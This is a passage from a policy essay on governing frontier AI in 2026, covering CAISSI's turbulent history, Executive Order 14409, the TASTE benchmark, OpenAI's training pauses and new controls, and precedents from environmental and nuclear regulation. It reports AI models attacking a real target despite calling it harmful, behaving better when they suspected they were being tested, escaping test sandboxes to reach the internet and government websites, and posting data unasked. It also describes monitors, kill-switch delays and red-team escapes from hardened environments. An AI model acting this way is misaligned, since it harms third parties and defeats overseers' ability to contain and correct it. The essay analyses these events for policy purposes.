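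The institute's investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), was useful in itself. Staff replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. It apparently recognized that the attack was wrong but carried it out anyway. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, since they might have behaved better only because they suspected that someone was watching.

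Anthropic published its own assessment and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Readers could therefore compare two accounts, but both came from organisations with something to lose. A government that makes testing compulsory should probably have someone other than the testers investigate testing accidents, and require testers to meet the same containment standards as the developers.

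### Three names and two directors

The American unit started as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Under President Biden, its job was to understand the risks of AI and advise on reducing them. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would focus more on the potential of commercial AI, while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

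The Commerce Department also told the unit to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This could conflict with its testing, because if the unit found a serious fault in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the finding to justify the kind of rule the unit is supposed to oppose.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's website. CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mission is to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

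Its leadership has been less stable than its mission. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director. Burns was gone within days, and accounts of why differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said the department changed its mind before Burns had finished the formalities of joining. Congressman Ro Khanna said Burns was ousted four days into the job. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026) wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The administration had fallen out with the company over military use of its models, but that doesn't prove the dispute caused Burns's departure.

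The next director, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would take over as acting director. Raman still held both jobs in November.

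Whatever the reason for Burns's departure after four days, it won't have helped recruitment, because few leading researchers will give up a well-paid job at an AI company for one that might end so soon.

### Ten million dollars

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the unit for fiscal 2026. If an experienced researcher costs $400,000 a year including overheads, the full amount would pay for 25 researchers and leave nothing for computers. The ordinary federal pay scale, which stopped at about $195,000 in 2025, is another obstacle to hiring them.

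Some legislators from both parties want to change this. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the unit in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient". According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he proposed $100 million, somewhat more than the $84 million that IFP recommends, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many critical technical experts the unit could hire. The cap seems odd, since these experts are what the unit most obviously lacks.

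With so little money, the unit has relied on outside expertise. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership the two began in 2025. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that when Scale tested about 30 frontier models, they generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway.

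This is a reasonable division of labour. Government staff chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale kept the questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them. But Scale wants to build many more tests for the government, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. A unit with few experts of its own would struggle to notice if a contractor's test favoured a particular company.

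Meanwhile, the unit's access to models was improving. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). It already had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The White House takes over

In June 2026, a week after Trump signed an executive order on AI, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the unit to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, says that staff were still expected to evaluate models internally.

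The pause affected more than American companies. Khanna complained in August that the unit had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though one might expect this administration to want that information public.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The commerce secretary had invited Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the unit. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

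In an Associated Press story on 8 November, two former officials said anonymously that the unit's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the president's staff might alter or tone down the unit's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the unit more attention and perhaps more money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice because the unit has stopped publishing.

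An informal arrangement is also worse than a formal one. If a law put the unit under the White House, Congress would at least know whom to question if a model passed the unit's tests and then caused harm.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, number 14409, sets up a federal process for testing the most advanced models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the text. In outline, it works like this:

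1. Several departments develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

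Taking part is voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits this and the 30-day limit to David Sacks, an influential adviser who by then worked outside the White House. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for review, and some officials wanted to make the process compulsory.

The order has little to do with alignment. Hacking skill is worth measuring because it determines how much damage a misaligned model could do, but it doesn't show whether the model will hack someone without being asked. The order wouldn't cover a model that deceived its own developer but was mediocre at hacking. The 30 days also come just before release, but several of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were still testing their models.

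The order gave officials about two months to design the framework, and they finished more or less on time. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the tests were ready, but the White House official it cited gave no immediate details of how the government would measure models or report the results. The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

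Only participating companies would get the details of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models, sources told Axios in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order requires a classified benchmark but has no provision on whether to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The press did learn that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

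The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gold's (2026) *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* reports that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October how far the industry had influenced the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but Cairncross's office still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

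It makes sense to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and criminals might learn from it. But this doesn't justify hiding who has to be tested, who gets early access or how a company can dispute a result. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, criticised the framework for concealing nearly all of this.

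The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

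That would make the assessments more independent of the companies. They would gain less independence from the government, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, but an engineer at Lincoln Laboratory probably still has less to fear from contradicting an official than someone who reports to that official.

### Can anyone judge alignment?

More money and independence would help only if experts had a reliable way to judge AI safety. The Associated Press story compares AI testing with car safety. Government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, measure the forces on the dummies, publish the data and set national standards. People can argue about how strict a standard should be, but everybody can see what the crash did to the dummy. Nobody has an equivalent way to measure whether a model will stay trustworthy once it has more power.

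A test called TASTE gives some idea of how hard it is to judge alignment work. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) assembled 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked AI models to choose the better one in each pair. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

With only 92 pairs, 60% means about 55 matches, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Newer models haven't clearly done better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two of them scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. So a government can't yet make up for a lack of experts by asking an AI model. Humans did better but still disagreed with the labels almost a quarter of the time. The labels are also opinions, so even a perfect score would only show agreement with the experts.

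An accuracy of 77% is quite good for research funding. Suppose a funder asks three people to compare two proposals and follows the majority. If each is right 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time, or 92% with five people. The gain would be smaller in practice because people in the same field tend to make the same mistakes, but a funder can tolerate a few bad choices.

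Deciding whether a system is safe is a different and harder problem than comparing two research proposals, so TASTE doesn't measure how often reviewers of safety cases would be wrong. But if they did no better, the consequences would be serious. Suppose developers submit 20 safety cases, five of them for dangerous systems, and a reviewer is right 77% of the time about both kinds. On average, the reviewer would approve about one dangerous system and refuse three or four safe ones.

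Officials could be stricter by requiring three independent reviewers to approve each system. A dangerous system would then pass only about 1% of the time, but more than half of the safe ones would fail. This supports the argument that a government could refuse doubtful systems without knowing how to fix them, though it would lose many useful ones. The approach would work less well against a deceptive model, because all three reviewers might miss the deception for the same reason.

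Reviewers can be much less accurate than that and still give companies a reason to be careful. In the penalty game described earlier, with a fine of 5, a regulator that is right 77% of the time scores (0.77 − 0.23) × 5, or 2.7, well above the 1 needed to make being careful worthwhile. At 60%, the score is exactly 1, and a company gains nothing by being careful. A safety case might therefore be worth requiring even if officials often misjudge it, but they shouldn't treat their approval as proof that a system is safe enough for an irreversible step.

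TASTE is relevant only to jobs that involve this kind of judgement. An inspector who checks how much computing power a company is using needs electricity records, an inventory of chips and access to the building. Someone who checks incident reports must find out whether a model entered another company's computers and whether its developer told the authorities in time. In both cases companies may hide evidence, and finding it takes skill, but investigators can eventually establish the facts. The claim that governments need a clear standard before they can help is therefore much stronger for approving systems than for counting computers.

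### Pay, mandate and independence

Judging alignment is also difficult for a developer's own safety team, and would be for a private auditor or an insurer. Government testers need to be about as good as the developers' staff, or they will add little to what the companies already know. UK AISI shows that a state can hire such people if it pays enough and gives them interesting work. Congress chose to give CAISI only $10 million, and has spent far more on other things.

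Officials could also change the unit's mandate. They could have trade negotiators resist foreign regulation instead, and let CAISI publish what it finds about American models without worrying how other governments will use it. They could add tests for deception and resistance to oversight to the hacking tests, as UK AISI has done. The NSA would still have a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes and might want to use the same abilities it is supposed to regard as dangerous. Unlike the mandate, that conflict comes from government itself, and no auditor or insurer would have it to the same degree.

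Secrecy is also partly a government problem, because only a state can classify a test and prosecute anyone who reveals the results. Companies hide things too. Anthropic redacted METR's report, for example, but METR could tell its readers that material was missing.

A law could partly protect the American unit. Congress could require it to publish results within, say, 60 days unless an official certified in writing that publication would endanger security, and could guarantee its budget for several years. Protecting the director from being fired would be harder, because the Supreme Court would probably give the head of a safety agency no more protection than it gave the Federal Trade Commission's commissioners. The British institute began without a law of its own and has relied largely on ministers' willingness to leave its researchers alone, which a less tolerant government might not share.

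For now, the two bodies partly check each other. An American official can stop CAISSI from publishing but has no authority over UK AISI, which tests some of the same companies' models. This check depends on UK AISI continuing to get access early enough to be useful. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government helps choose which trusted partners see a covered model before its release, and in August it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

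## What AI developers have done without binding rules

House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks AI companies that want to slow down should do it themselves. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he said in September 2026, according to NPR. In two television interviews described in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026), he argued that companies can halt their work at any time, are responsible for the safety of their own products, and know more about the technology than Congress does. Johnson said he would have called the House back from recess to vote "if we had a solution", but he saw no agreement among the companies about what the guardrails should be.

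House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House meeting on 29 September at which company leaders signed the voluntary accord with President Trump. He told the press that day that much of what Congress's working groups had written about AI in 2024 was already obsolete because the labs were so far ahead (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). He used this pacing problem as a reason to leave safety to the companies.

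### Why companies might restrain themselves

A developer's staff can see a model's faults during training, often before anybody outside the company knows the model exists. They can stop a training run the same day, without waiting for a bill or a comment period. Failures also cost the company money, because a harmed customer may sue and buy its next system from a competitor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI and Anthropic are heading for stock market listings, so they also have future shareholders to reassure.

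These incentives are weakest for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, as in the earlier example of the $500 billion developer. Johnson's remark about guardrails also counts against his own proposal, because if the companies disagree about what is safe, each will follow its own standard and the public will be exposed to whatever the least careful one does.

Still, nobody has to settle this by theory alone. Several developers faced serious safety problems in 2026, and their responses are partly on record.

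### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, after its models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then resumed the work in stages, as engineers made each part more secure.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. A model at this level could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires adequate safeguards for such a model during development, even if nobody plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until the safeguards were ready.

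OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

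The next pause came after an OpenAI agent escaped its network restrictions on 20 September. The agent was practising web searches on a stored copy of the internet and was not supposed to have access to the real one, but it found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that this was impossible. The company stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. Work resumed on 1 October.

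It isn't clear that OpenAI acted within hours. The company dates the pause from 20 September, but Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided to halt development on or just after Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing some other incidents. If Condon is right, OpenAI stopped one run promptly but let the rest continue for about five days. That is slow for a company whose models may be trying to escape, though faster than any legislature could act.

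The pauses are good evidence for Johnson's view. No official ordered them, and OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

### The controls that followed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November, sets out the system it has built since July. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the main parts:

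- OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its own models try to break out of the training environment.
- Monitors track everything the frontier research models do. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
- A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before the public can.
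- Outside organisations test the most capable models before release.

The best-known control is a central shutdown system. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, and that output also stops if the system itself goes down. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had not worked during the September escape, and this design may have been a response to that failure.

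The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to intervene. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. A model could have kept going for about an hour before anyone ordered a pause. The automatic pause that OpenAI described in November removes most of this delay when a model reaches the internet, but a person may still need to judge subtler misbehaviour.

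OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. On a fixed budget, a developer would have to run them about a sixth less, which is a real handicap against a rival that doesn't monitor its models. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had not monitored all of its training and testing that involved tools, and had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest.

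OpenAI has also tested the new defences. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company's strongest models, acting as attackers, had found ways out of hardened environments and new routes to the internet. It's better for the company's own testers to find these than for a model in training to do so. But it also means that engineers at one of the richest AI companies still hadn't closed every gap, even after a very public embarrassment.

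In November, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is close to the access that the AI Futures Project wanted auditors to have, except that OpenAI chose the assessors and could end the arrangement.

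### Did anyone else stop?

Anthropic did not join the August pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. The Next Web adds that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report. Until then, Anthropic had usually been more openly cautious than OpenAI.

So one leading company stopped some of its work while a close rival carried on, contrary to the simplest version of the race argument. But the pauses were short, lasting two weeks in August and 11 days in September. At the four-month doubling rate, a company that made no progress for those 25 days would fall about 15% behind. OpenAI lost less than that in August, because much of its other work continued. A one-year halt would leave it behind by a factor of eight, and no frontier developer has tried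 anything like that.

The pauses also ended when OpenAI was satisfied with its own safeguards, and no outside body had to agree. By 18 November, EconoTimes was reporting that the company had rated two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cybersecurity. The framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough, but the finding that slowed OpenAI down in August had become a normal feature of its models three months later.

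The companies doubt that restraint by one developer can last. In June, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. Goldstein (2026) quotes its reason in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead." By mid-September the four biggest labs had endorsed slowing down, as Phifer reports, but endorsing a slowdown does not commit them to a date or a limit.

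OpenAI has come to much the same conclusion. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a post in which the company said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a lab holding back alone can fall behind. It wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards work before passing each one. It did not specify where the thresholds should be or how to pass the first check, which concerns how well people can monitor a model. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also called for "government interventions that shift incentives" alongside collective action by the labs. Johnson may reply that companies always say such things and can stop whenever they like. They can, but the company that has paused the most is now among those asking for help.

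### Models that left their tests

Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's reached outside systems, in four incidents the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic called this misaligned behaviour and found no attempt by the models to hide it. Meta, Google and UK AISI also had incidents.

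These events count against the claim that developers can be relied on to contain what they build. They are weaker evidence of race pressure, because a company with no competitors might also misconfigure a test, and a government tester made the same sort of mistake. Competition could still have contributed, for example by leaving engineers too little time to check the set-up or by making complete monitoring look too expensive. IFP mentions this as a future danger if AI starts to improve faster than companies' controls do. An investigator would need to know how much time or money the testers had asked for and been refused, which the published accounts don't include.

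Some AI developers have disclosed problems with their own systems without binding rules requiring them to. Anthropic published an account of its own models behaving badly, which other developers could use to check their own tests. OpenAI told several federal agencies about incidents involving their websites. In one incident, according to Condon, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and then, without being asked, posted it elsewhere on the internet.

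However, those incidents happened over the summer, and OpenAI did not disclose them until late September. Transluce, the AI evaluator that later became one of OpenAI's assessors, separately reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, according to the state's attorney general. Some disclosures were also hard to avoid, because the victim of a break-in can announce it.

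A company that reports many incidents may just be more honest than one that reports none. If customers and politicians punish companies for reporting incidents, companies will report fewer of them. A rule that required every company to report would remove this disadvantage. Under OpenAI's current procedure, employees can propose an incident for publication, but an internal safety group settles any disagreement.

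### Promises that depend on rivals

Most of the restraint described so far rests on safety policies that the companies wrote for themselves and can rewrite. Two of the leading companies have cited competitors when rewriting theirs.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities and a pause in training if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If Anthropic were in second place, it could therefore continue at the same level of risk. Anthropic justified the change by pointing to its competitors, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict.

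If Anthropic would have broken its old promise under pressure, withdrawing it in advance was more honest. And if a careful company stops and a reckless one takes its place, the world may be no safer. But these arguments for giving up on unilateral promises are also reasons not to rely on them.

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". One company's carelessness could therefore lower the standard at another, though OpenAI promised not to adjust its requirements lightly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

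There is no public sign that OpenAI has used it. In August 2026 the company did nearly the opposite, following the strict part of its framework while Anthropic declined to pause. The framework seems to have mattered, because OpenAI had used it to decide before Astra existed what a Critical result would require. That same month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Much of it dated from 2023 and dealt with dangers that were then hypothetical, so a revision was reasonable. But the people writing the new thresholds know what OpenAI's latest models can do and work for a company that wants to release them. Under the framework as it stood, OpenAI's leaders could also reject their safety advisers' recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

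OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues for a higher standard, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. This is sensible, but such documents don't guarantee safety. OpenAI had already written a safety case for the training run involved in the September escape, and one of the document's main assumptions was false.

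### Independent grades and employees' fears

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a moratorium, graded the safety practices of eight developers in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got some form of D. In the category of existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at or above human level, no company scored higher than a D.

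The institute wants much stricter regulation, but a panel of independent experts set the grades. A bigger limitation is that the panel relied largely on published documents and the companies' survey answers, so a company with good written policies may outscore one that runs good tests but doesn't publicize them. The grades also predate the incidents and pauses of 2026. They are most useful for showing how much companies differ. The more careless companies limit how safe the race can be, and the gap between a C+ and a D suggests that pressure from customers and investors hadn't brought the weaker companies up to the level of the best.

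On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at these two companies, which had received the highest grades, no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

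"Many" is imprecise, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But neither company did much to contradict these employees. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The report supports Johnson's premise that insiders see problems first. It also exposes a gap in his argument, because part of the case for self-restraint is that customers will punish a careless company, and an internal model has no customers. The company could still use the model for research, and would have a strong reason to if it might help build the next one before rivals do. Holding back a release is therefore a much weaker restraint than it looks. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking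 abilities. That decision probably protected the public from misuse, but it would have done little about a misaligned model used inside the company.

### How voluntary was it?

Companies did some of this under legal or political pressure, so they might do less if governments left them alone.

| What the companies did | Pressure that might help explain it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August | California requires large developers to follow their published safety plans; the EU had been able to fine them since 2 August |
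| Developers disclosed incidents | California and the EU require reports of some serious incidents |
| OpenAI paused training in September | Members of Congress were demanding action, and some of the incidents involved federal websites |
| OpenAI admitted outside assessors in November | Illinois had passed a law requiring yearly audits, and the White House accord promised external review |

California's law may matter most here because a developer can be fined for ignoring its own safety plan, which makes part of a voluntary policy a duty. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out how the company meets its duties under the California and EU laws. It mainly covers models OpenAI has released, along with some risks from internal models that might get around human oversight. A court would have to decide whether the promise in OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework to hold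 back a Critical model is also enforceable.

The law can't explain everything OpenAI did. California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for the company. Under California's law, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured, so most of the break-ins probably didn't qualify. They may also fall under the EU's research exemption. And no statute required OpenAI to stop reinforcement learning for two weeks or to spend a fifth more on computing. The company seems to have done at least some of this because its own staff were alarmed.

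Hours before the White House meeting, Johnson said he hoped that any AI guardrails would be voluntary and thought the companies were heading that way because "they see the handwriting on the wall" (CNBC remarks quoted in Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’*, 2026). If he is right, the companies were restraining themselves partly because they expected Congress to act if they didn't. A firm promise that Congress would never regulate AI would then make voluntary safety less likely, and would most affect the companies that had been doing the least.

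## What regulating other dangerous technologies has achieved

Governments have been regulating advanced AI for only a few years, so supporters and critics of regulation both argue from earlier cases. Critics cite American environmental reviews, nuclear power and risky virus research, while supporters cite the ozone layer, leaded petrol and aviation. These cases differ in how quickly officials corrected their mistakes, who captured or resisted the rules, and whether the main harm declined.

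### Environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since January 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Maxwell Tabarrok uses it in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* as his main example of a successful campaign that backfired, because the law now obstructs some clean energy projects. Tabarrok thinks AI safety advocates shouldn't expect to do much better, especially since many of them want officials to issue permits for AI models.

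The reviews are slow. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the most thorough kind took a median of 26 months among those finished in 2024. That was down from 43 months in 2019. At the four-month doubling rate, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow about 90-fold during a 26-month review. About 99% of environmental analyses take a shorter route, but a permit for a frontier model would probably resemble the slowest 1%, because few projects would be as contentious.

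Tabarrok is also right that the law came to favour the oil and gas industry in some ways. In 2005 Congress allowed the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the country's federal land, to approve certain drilling without a new review. High Country News' *Is the BLM practicing unsafe CX* reports that the bureau issued about 6,100 drilling permits this way from 2006 to 2008, or 28% of its total. Congress's auditors at the GAO found the rules confusing and often violated. Their *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009) records that the bureau tightened its guidance in 2010, but an oil and gas trade association sued, and in 2011 a court blocked the guidance nationwide because the bureau had skipped the proper rulemaking procedure. By the end of 2016 Congress still hadn't clarified the law.

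The evidence that NEPA has held back wind and solar power is more mixed. Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* found that full reviews took about 27 months for solar projects and 45 for wind, compared with an average of 54 for all major projects. Many of the wind and solar projects then took years to build for other reasons, such as trouble raising money or connecting to the grid. Projects that went through NEPA supplied only a small fraction of the renewable capacity added from 2010 to 2023. That could mean the law hardly affects renewable energy, or that it deters developers from building on federal land, and we can't tell which from these figures.

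Lawsuits add to the delay, even when they fail. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) found that opponents sued over nearly two-thirds of large solar projects and over half of pipelines. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* found that the government and developers won most cases over wind and solar projects, but that lawsuits helped to end three projects and seriously delayed six more. In disputes over forest management, ten groups brought 67% of the challenges and lost most of them, yet the cases they lost added 3.7 years on average, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*.

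Congress gave the reviews a two-year deadline in 2023, after 53 years. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a much larger overhaul, which limits the scope and length of reviews and the lawsuits that can follow. Geman (2026) reports in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* that fossil fuel and renewable energy companies both supported it, while many environmental groups lobbied against it. The new law might overcorrect. Before it passed, Bookbinder (2026) warned in the memo *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* that it would permanently fix the terms of a project's federal permits, so officials could not tighten them no matter what they learned later. A similar rule for AI models would be disastrous, because their faults often come to light after release.

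It is hard to say how much environmental damage NEPA has prevented, because agencies must study the harm a project would do but can approve it anyway. A safety case that officials had to read but couldn't reject would have the same weakness.

### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Tabarrok's other main precedent is nuclear technology, which governments restricted at home while racing to build bombs. For roughly three decades after 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors. A Georgia utility eventually built two, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion. Nuclear power's share of world electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%, although nuclear plants generated roughly as much in 2024 as in 2006.

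Nobody has died of acute radiation sickness after an accident at a US commercial reactor, so in a narrow sense the safety rules worked. But coal causes hundreds of times as many deaths per unit of electricity as nuclear power, mostly through air pollution. If strict rules led utilities to burn coal instead of building reactors, the rules may well have caused more deaths than they prevented.

Regulation only partly explains the stagnation. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the early 1970s, interest rates rose, and gas later became cheap. Governments that wanted reactors could evidently get them. France began a large state-led programme in 1974 and was getting about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power by 1990.

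The American nuclear regulator did change its ways, sometimes quickly. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety, which made it prone to capture by the industry. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, 20 years after the private industry began. Later corrections came faster. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission reported within seven months, and the industry had set up its own inspection body by December. A year after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the US regulator ordered American plants to prepare for similar disasters.

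The military half of Tabarrok's argument is stronger, but governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now, and the number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. Inspectors can look for the large plants that make bomb material, and they have improved with practice. In 1991 they learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, and in 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved tougher inspections.

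Governments seem able to hold a technology back for decades, which could encourage anyone who wants AI to slow down. But they held back nuclear power stations much more than nuclear weapons, and a limit on AI training that exempted armed forces might likewise hold back civilian AI much more than military AI.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

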